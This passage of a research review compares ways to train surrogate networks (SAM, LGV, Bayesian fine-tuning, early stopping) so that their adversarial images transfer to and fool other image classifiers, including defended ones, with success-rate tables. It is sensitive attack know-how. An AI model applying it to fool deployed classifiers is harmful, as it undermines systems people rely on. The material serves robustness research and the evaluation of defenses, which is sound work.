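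Adaptive sharpness, the measure behind ASAM, solves this part of the problem by scaling the shift in each weight to that weight's size. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main rescalings possible in ResNets and vision transformers don't change this measure.

A network's confidence can still distort this measure, as it can distort the ordinary Hessian. Suppose a two-class network computes the score wx, correctly classifies an image with x = 1, and gives the correct class probability p. Raising w from 2 to 10 changes none of the network's predictions, but the curvature of the loss relative to the weight's size, w²p(1 − p), falls from 0.42 to 0.005. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness after dividing each network's class scores by their spread.

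### Sharpness and generalization

Even with these corrections, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness predicted accuracy on new images poorly. They compared 56 vision transformers with the same architecture, all trained on ImageNet with different regularization and data augmentation. The correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also tested fine-tuned image and language models. Overall, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to accuracy. In several cases, the sharper models did better on test data that differed from the training data.

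Sharpness seems more informative in other settings. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) argues that the counterexamples are artificial and that sharpness and test error are strongly correlated in practice. It cites a study by Jiang and colleagues in which sharpness measures were the best predictors of generalization among more than 40 candidates. Andriushchenko and colleagues reply that such evidence comes from small datasets such as CIFAR-10. Most of the surrogate experiments that measured or varied sharpness also used CIFAR-10.

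In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) found three situations among two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies good generalization. In the second, some of the flattest networks generalize badly, and algorithms that minimize sharpness fail to find ones that generalize well. In the third, such badly generalizing networks also exist, but the algorithms still find ones that generalize well, so flatness alone cannot explain the algorithms' success. The same could be true of SAM surrogates, whose good transfer shows that SAM works but not that flatness is the reason.

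*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reported that none of the flat minima in its high-dimensional experiments performed as well as the sharp ones. Its explanation is that a network trained on a large dataset probably ends at weights that would be a sharp minimum on a smaller dataset. If so, an attacker who has only part of the target's training data should not expect the flattest minimum to be most like the target.

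None of this settles whether flatness itself improves transfer, because sharpness could predict transfer even where it fails to predict accuracy. On ImageNet, large-ρ SAM lowered the surrogate's accuracy but greatly improved its transfer.

### Comparing surrogates of the same architecture

The rescaling problem remains when the models share an architecture, because two ResNet-50s trained differently can have weights of different sizes in the same layer. SAM, weight averaging and a different learning rate may all change those sizes as well as the function the network computes. The comparison of 56 vision transformers also shows that sharpness can be uninformative even when the architecture is fixed and the measure allows for rescaling.

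Comparisons between neighboring checkpoints of one run are safer. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Gubri and colleagues, the learning rate after the first drop was 0.01, the weight decay 0.0005 and the momentum 0.9. With 391 training steps per epoch, weight decay alone would shrink the weights by about 2% per epoch, far too slowly to explain the abrupt change in sharpness at the drop. This shrinkage would also have the opposite effect, since smaller weights before a batch normalization layer raise the curvature.

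Over the 50 epochs before the second learning-rate drop, weight decay alone could shrink the weights to 38% of their size and raise the curvature of such layers sevenfold. The actual change should be smaller because gradient steps make the weights larger again. After the second drop, the learning rate is so low that weight decay could raise the curvature by only about a fifth, so any larger rise in sharpness would need another explanation.

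Andriushchenko and colleagues distinguish a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are closely correlated, from a weaker one, that the flattest networks generalize well even if some sharp networks do too. Single LGV networks are flatter than the network they came from but are worse surrogates, which is evidence against the strong version for transfer. The weaker version is harder to test, because that would require measuring adaptive sharpness and success rates for dozens of surrogates of one architecture, trained in different ways.

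### SAM and adversarial robustness

The flatness and robust-feature explanations may also be compatible. If SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, the feature explanation predicts that SAM surrogates will transfer well. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained a version of ResNet-18 with SAM and attacked it directly with ten-step PGD. The table gives its accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10.

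| Training | No attack | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.2 | 95.5 | 48.9 | 10.2 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial training at 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 |

Accuracy under attack kept rising with the radius, while ordinary accuracy was highest at the smaller radii. Transfer on CIFAR-10 also improved at radii larger than those best for ordinary accuracy, so robustness is a plausible link between the radius and transfer. But the SAM networks are only slightly robust, since even the network trained with the largest radius had 15.6% accuracy under attack at 2/255, half the usual budget in the surrogate experiments.

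*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) extended these experiments with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. With the length of the whole perturbation limited to 32/255, SAM at ρ = 0.4 raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 31.7% to 51.8%. For ρ = 0.3, the paper lists this accuracy as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under attack rose from 11.4% to 25.4%. The paper highlights a larger rise, from 3.4%, but that baseline was trained with Adam, which produced a less robust network than SGD did.

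The effect also appears outside ResNets and in text models. SAM raised a small vision transformer's accuracy under attack from 21.3% to 24.2%. In a sentiment classifier for film reviews, it lowered the success rate of one word-level attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%.

### Why training on shifted weights could protect against shifted pixels

Wei and colleagues explain the effect by comparing changes to the input and to the weights of a layer that multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by E adds Ex. The two are equal if E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖². For example, with W = (2, 1), x = (3, 4) and δ = (0.3, −0.4), the change to the input raises the output by 0.2, and so does adding (0.024, 0.032) to the weights. If the network's loss on an image stays low under all small changes to these weights, it must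 also stay low under small changes to the image.

This is one way flatness in weight space can lead to flatness in input space, but it applies only loosely to SAM. SAM computes one weight shift for a whole batch of images, but each image would need its own shift to mimic its worst perturbation. A convolutional layer also applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so changing them cannot reproduce an arbitrary change to the pixels.

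Both papers also analyze a simple model in which SAM favors robust features. The label y is +1 or −1. One robust feature equals y with probability p, and each of n non-robust features has mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. A linear classifier gives weight 1 to each non-robust feature and weight w to the robust one. The best value of w under each kind of training is:

- ordinary training: w* = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2η)
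- adversarial training with budget ε < η: w = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2(η − ε))
- SAM with a small radius ρ: w ≈ w* · (1 + ⅔ρ²)

With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, ordinary training gives the robust feature a weight of 11. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles it to 22, but SAM with a radius of 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that SAM needs a much larger perturbation than adversarial training to have the same effect.

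Even the small increase for SAM is an overestimate. The published proof by Wei and colleagues leaves out the variance of the summed non-robust features, which equals n, the number of those features. Including it changes ⅔ρ² to ρ²/(3n), so with 100 non-robust features the increase is 200 times smaller. Their version of SAM also shifts only the robust feature's weight, while real SAM shifts all the weights. The model therefore shows that SAM can in principle favor robust features, but it does not explain the size of the measured robustness gains.

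### Robust features or fewer specific weaknesses

A network may be more accurate under a small attack because it uses more robust features or because it has lost weaknesses that no other network shares. Crawford and colleagues' results favor the second explanation, since SAM made network-specific weaknesses much rarer but did not make shared features more robust.

If SAM mainly removes such weaknesses, it fits the version of the feature explanation in which only the most brittle features hurt transfer. Flatness in weight space could then be how SAM removes them, and the flatness and feature explanations would describe the same process. This would not support the broader claim that surrogates transfer better when they shift from non-robust to robust features. The dataset-swap experiments had already cast doubt on that claim for early stopping.

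Researchers could test the broader claim by training networks with several SAM radii on the conflicting-features dataset of Benz and colleagues, where a network's predictions show which kind of feature it relies on. If larger radii led to more predictions based on robust features, SAM would be favoring those features. If that share hardly changed while accuracy under attack still rose, the extra robustness would have to come from something else.

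A second test could match surrogates for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the large-ρ SAM surrogate of Gubri and colleagues transferred much better than their slightly adversarially trained one. Attacking both surrogates directly at 1/255 would measure their robustness. If they were about equally robust, robustness could not explain the difference in transfer. On ImageNet the two surrogates transferred about equally well, so the answer might depend on the dataset.

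## How the methods compare in strength, cost and combination

The methods for training better surrogates differ in what they change, how much training they need and what the attacker must have at the start. The table gives success rates (%) for a fully trained surrogate and then for the improved one, with the number of targets in brackets. The perturbation budget is 4/255, except for Bayesian fine-tuning on ImageNet, which used 8/255. The amounts of training are for ImageNet.

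| Method | What changes | Extra training | What the attacker needs | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | stopping point | none (23% less) | checkpoints, validation targets | 56.1 → 70.2 (10) | 17.8 → 20.0 (10) |
| SWA | one network averaged from late checkpoints | almost none | late checkpoints | 56.1 → 60.3 (10) | 17.8 → 20.8 (10) |
| Large-ρ SAM | training objective | as much again | training data, a tuned radius | 56.1 → 85.5 (10) | 17.8 → 48.8 (10) |
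| cSGLD | 15 networks from noisy cycles | 225 epochs instead of 130 | training data, storage | 72.7 → 88.7 (1) | 57.8 → 90.8 (1) |
| LGV | 40 networks from a high learning rate | 10 epochs | pretrained network, training data, storage | 43.1 → 79.2 (6) | 23.1 → 70.9 (8) |
| Random weight noise | a new noisy copy at each attack step | none | pretrained network | 43.1 → 57.4 (6) | 23.1 → 31.4 (8) |
| Bayesian fine-tuning with SWAG | objective, and a new sample at each attack step | 10 epochs with two gradients per step | pretrained network, training data | 43.1 → 83.4 (6) | 27.7 → 91.3 (10) |

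These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because the surrogates, targets and budgets differ between papers. For example, the cSGLD results are for a single target with the same architecture as the surrogate, while the ImageNet average for SAM includes two transformers that are very hard to fool.

Results for the same method can differ between papers by the same researchers. Gubri and colleagues reported an average success rate for LGV of 70.9% on eight targets at 4/255 in the LGV paper, but 65.5% on the same eight architectures in *Going Further*. For an ordinary surrogate with random resizing of the image, the average was 47.1% in the first paper and 56.8% in the second. The surrogates were trained for 130 and 90 epochs respectively, and the attack settings may also have differed. A gap of five or ten points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

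### Results on the same targets

*Going Further* also includes a fairer comparison that uses ResNet-50 surrogates and the same ten ImageNet targets throughout. The table shows average success rates (%) at three budgets. Some of these averages were calculated from the results for individual targets.

| Surrogate | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SGD | 7.3 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| Early-stopped SGD | 8.6 | 20.0 | 38.2 |
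| Averaged LGV model | 17.9 | 38.7 | 60.2 |
| Slight adversarial training | 17.9 | 49.7 | 76.6 |
| Large-ρ SAM | 25.2 | 48.8 | 69.0 |
| Full LGV set | 24.8 | 53.5 | 72.1 |
| LGV set started from large-ρ SAM | 25.2 | 54.7 | 73.7 |

Among the single networks, SAM transfers far better than the averaged LGV model at every budget. Slight adversarial training is much worse than SAM at 2/255 but better at 8/255, where its attacks fool the two transformers on almost 39% of images, compared with 9% and 19% for SAM.

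The full LGV set performs about as well as SAM and needs much less training if the attacker can download a pretrained network. An ImageNet epoch takes a forward and backward pass on each of about 1.28 million images, so LGV's ten extra epochs take as many passes as 50-step attacks on 256,000 images. SAM computes a second gradient at each training step, which adds nine times as many passes over 90 epochs.

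An attacker who wants to perturb only a few hundred images would therefore use nearly all the computation for training. Changing the attack instead may be more efficient. With random resizing, the ordinary surrogate reached 47.0% at 4/255 without extra training, almost as much as SAM without resizing.

### What other techniques add to SAM

Combining two methods can show whether they help for the same reason. If they do, the second should add little to the first. Gubri and colleagues applied nine existing techniques to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to one trained with large-ρ SAM.

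Three of the techniques (LGV, Ghost Networks and the skip-gradient method) change the surrogate. Ghost Networks randomly switches off parts of the network or weakens its skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. The skip-gradient method gives more weight to gradients that flow through those connections. The other six techniques change the image or the way the attack updates it. The table shows success rates (%) at 4/255.

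| Technique added to I-FGSM | SGD surrogate | SAM surrogate | Gain with SGD | Gain with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 48.8 | | |
| LGV | 53.5 | 54.7 | 35.7 | 5.9 |
| Ghost Networks | 27.8 | 52.8 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| Skip-gradient method | 29.3 | 51.5 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| Random resizing | 47.0 | 72.5 | 29.2 | 23.7 |
| Copies with scaled pixel values | 26.9 | 56.7 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Gradient smoothing over nearby images | 24.9 | 59.4 | 7.1 | 10.6 |
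| Momentum | 26.8 | 59.6 | 9.0 | 10.8 |
| Nesterov momentum, which looks a step ahead | 22.3 | 46.5 | 4.5 | −2.3 |
| RAP | 26.2 | 56.2 | 8.4 | 7.4 |

The three techniques that change the surrogate add much less to SAM than to SGD, while the others, except Nesterov momentum, add about as much to both. It seems likely that SAM already provides some of the benefit of varying the surrogate, perhaps by shrinking the part of the gradient specific to one network. The SAM surrogate still had room to improve, since resizing raised its success rate to 72.5%.

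Gubri and colleagues nevertheless call SAM and LGV complementary, arguing that SAM trains one generic representation while LGV combines several different ones. The gain from 53.5% to 54.7% is weak support for this, and at 2/255 the combination was no better than SAM alone. At 4/255, starting from SAM helped LGV on the two Inception networks and on VGG19, where success rose from 64.4% to 70.3%, but on the ResNet-50 target success fell from 93.3% to 88.7%. Gubri and colleagues suggest that LGV's ordinary SGD updates may conflict with the earlier SAM training.

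That conflict would also make the overlap harder to interpret. If ten epochs at a high learning rate undo much of the SAM training, LGV will end up with similar networks from either starting point, even if SAM and LGV help for different reasons.

There is good evidence that LGV can undo earlier training. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* ran LGV on the most robust of its defended CIFAR-10 surrogates. Ordinary targets then misclassified 95.5% of the perturbed images, while no other attack from that surrogate exceeded 33%. The paper suggests that LGV's extra epochs made the surrogate less robust, and therefore more like an ordinary network. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, using SAM for LGV's updates avoided this problem, but starting from a SAM-trained surrogate was still only two points better than starting from an SGD-trained one.

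### RAP and flatness in input space

RAP, short for reverse adversarial perturbation, looks for adversarial images in flat regions of input space, much as SAM looks for weights in flat regions of weight space. Before each update, it finds the small shift n of the perturbed image that lowers the surrogate's loss the most. It then computes the gradient at the shifted image:

max over δ of [ min L(x + δ + n), over all shifts n within a smaller budget ]

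In the earlier example of misaligned losses, an ordinary attack would select the sharp peak, because the loss there is 6, compared with 4 at the flat peak. RAP with a radius of 0.5 would select the flat peak, because the loss 0.5 away from it is 3.5, compared with 1 at the same distance from the sharp peak.

Gubri and colleagues let RAP shift the image by up to two thirds of the attack budget and gave it five steps to find the worst shift. RAP reached 26.2% with the SGD surrogate and 56.2% with the SAM surrogate. The SAM surrogate reached 48.75% without RAP, so RAP added 7.45 points, about as much as it added to SGD. Gubri and colleagues conclude that SAM makes the surrogate's representation more generic, while RAP keeps the adversarial image from overfitting a single representation.

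This result is some evidence against the idea that flat weights help mainly by broadening the peaks in input space, because if they did, RAP should have added less to SAM. But SAM may broaden the peaks without making them as wide as the region RAP searches. RAP was also not a very strong test of flatness, since it gained slightly less than momentum in these experiments despite using about six gradients per step instead of one.

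RAP did better in *Delving into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, RAP fooled an Inception v3 on 63.0% of images, compared with 37.4% for momentum and 17.7% for I-FGSM. Repeating the SAM combination with those settings would be more informative.

### LGV with resizing, momentum and skip gradients

Gubri and colleagues found that LGV works well with both resizing and momentum. On their eight targets, momentum raised LGV's average success rate from 70.9% to 74.0%, resizing raised it to 75.7%, and the two together raised it to 81.6%. The combination helped most on the two Inception networks, raising success from 58.1% to 78.6% on v1 and from 25.3% to 45.4% on v3. They explain that resizing accounts for kinds of invariance that different architectures have learned and that momentum smooths the attack's updates,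 neither of which LGV does.

The skip-gradient method lowered LGV's average success rate to 66.4%. It reduced success on five targets, such as ResNet-50 (from 95.4% to 86.9%), and increased it on three, such as Inception v3 (from 25.3% to 31.7%). Ghost Networks also lowered the average slightly, to 69.0%. Gubri and colleagues argue that both methods are poor approximations to sampling nearby weights, which LGV does directly.

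This explanation fits the Ghost Networks result better than the skip-gradient result. The skip-gradient method reduced success on four ResNet-family targets and a DenseNet, all of which have skip connections, and increased it on VGG19 and the two Inception networks, which have none. Similarly, in *Going Further*, adding the method to the SAM surrogate at 4/255 reduced success on the four ResNet-family targets and increased it on the other six.

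The SAM surrogate is a single network, so the method can't have interfered with sampling there. It may instead make the surrogate's gradient less like that of an ordinary ResNet. That could hurt transfer to ResNet targets once LGV or SAM has made the surrogate match them well, but still help against other architectures.

### Fair comparisons and stronger attacks

Researchers often show that a new method improves an old attack without comparing it properly with similar methods. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, 2022) therefore sorted attacks by how they work and compared those in the same category under equal conditions. Of the five methods they tested that randomly alter the image, the earliest, random resizing, performed best when all five used the same number of copies. Some attacks also became less effective after about ten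 steps, so comparing attacks at a single arbitrary number of steps can favor one over another.

Zhao and colleagues also found that attacks with the same pixel budget can differ greatly in how visible their perturbations are. The surrogate comparisons above control for the budget but not for visibility, so some of the gains may come with more noticeable changes to the image.

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced the benchmark TA-Bench, which tests methods with both a basic and a strong attack. The basic attack is I-FGSM. The strong one adds noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, resizes and shifts the image, and uses a form of momentum. They chose this combination by testing many alternatives on ten surrogate architectures.

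The table gives success rates (%) for ResNet-50 surrogates at 8/255, averaged over nine other networks, including four vision transformers and several recent convolutional networks. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point away from the distribution of ordinary images.

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| LGV | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 36.6 | 72.9 |
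| Adversarial training | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| DRA | 51.5 | 48.9 |

Switching to the strong attack raised the ordinary surrogate's success rate by 52 points, more than any of the training methods did with I-FGSM. It also reduced the benefit of better surrogates. LGV's lead over the ordinary surrogate fell from 13 points to 4, and Bayesian fine-tuning's fell from 24 to 9. Adversarial training and DRA were the best options with I-FGSM but did worse than ordinary training with the strong attack. This agrees with Jiang and Chen's finding that random resizing can hurt attacks from robust surrogates.

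Li and colleagues did not test SAM. In *Going Further*, SAM's lead over SGD shrank only from 31 points to 25.5 when both used random resizing, so its lead may shrink less than LGV's under a strong attack. But resizing is only one part of the strong attack, and the targets in that experiment were mostly older convolutional networks.

TA-Bench also shows how much a surrogate's training can matter, because three of its vision transformers, ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, share an architecture but were trained differently. Li and colleagues combined their strong attack with one designed for transformers, which treats parts of a single network as an ensemble. The average success rate was 64.1% with ViT-B as the surrogate, 81.4% with DeiT-B and 75.3% with BEiT-B. DeiT-B beat every ResNet-50 in the table above, though each surrogate attacked a slightly different set of nine targets. None of these transformers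 was trained to find flat minima, so SAM or weight averaging might improve them further.

### Transformers and defended targets

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (February 2026) tests surrogates on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defenses, at a perturbation budget of 16/255. The table shows success rates (%) on two transformers, an adversarially trained network and DiffPure, a defense that tries to remove the perturbation before classification. The last column averages the rates over all 13 targets. Adversarial weight tuning (AWT) adjusts the surrogate's weights during the attack so that adversarial images lie in flatter, smoother regions.

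| Method | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, ordinary ResNet-50 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| LGV | 28.0 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 18.0 | 58.8 |
| Bayesian fine-tuning | 53.7 | 82.1 | 48.6 | 24.8 | 74.1 |
| AWT | 60.0 | 81.3 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 74.4 |
| DRA | 75.3 | 86.4 | 70.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 |

The benchmark lists LGV and Bayesian fine-tuning with attacks on four networks at once, so comparing them with each other is safer than comparing them with the other rows. Bayesian fine-tuning beat LGV on all 13 targets. Neither did much against the adversarially trained network, where even I-FGSM reached 39.7%.

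DRA did far better than the other methods in the 2026 benchmark, but worse than an ordinary surrogate with TA-Bench's strong attack. The 2026 benchmark uses twice TA-Bench's budget and mostly a simple momentum attack, and both choices may favor surrogates with smoother gradients. A ranking from one benchmark may therefore not hold at a smaller budget or with a stronger attack.

Results on a larger collection of models also suggest that LGV is mainly useful against undefended targets. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, LGV from ordinary surrogates was the best of nine attacks on 12 undefended CIFAR-10 models, raising their average error from 6.0% to 98.4% at 8/255. On 68 undefended ImageNet models, it ranked fifth, raising error from 24.2% to 63.1% at 4/255, compared with 71.1% for the best attack. But it raised the error of defended models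 by only 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.9 points on ImageNet.

Using a defended surrogate raised the best gain on defended CIFAR-10 models to 17.2 points. The attack that achieved this combines momentum and gradient smoothing. LGV gained at most 9.3 points with defended surrogates, perhaps because its extra training removed some of their robustness.

### Which gains other groups have reproduced

LGV has the most independent support, since several groups have run it and found that it improves on an ordinary surrogate. The 2026 benchmark independently tests Bayesian fine-tuning, unlike TA-Bench, which was built by the researchers who developed that method. Gubri and colleagues and Li and colleagues each found a clear gain from random weight noise without any training, on different datasets.

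Benz and colleagues and Gubri and colleagues both found that early stopping helped on CIFAR-10. The gain on ImageNet is less certain, as it was only about two points in *Going Further*. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* confirmed that SAM improves surrogates, but the evidence that a very large radius helps further comes mainly from Gubri and colleagues. The evidence for cSGLD also comes largely from its developers' experiments, because Li and colleagues reused the published success rates when they compared their method with it.

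None of these benchmarks includes cSGLD, early stopping or a surrogate trained with SAM. Adding large-ρ SAM would require no new training, since Gubri and colleagues have published their trained models.
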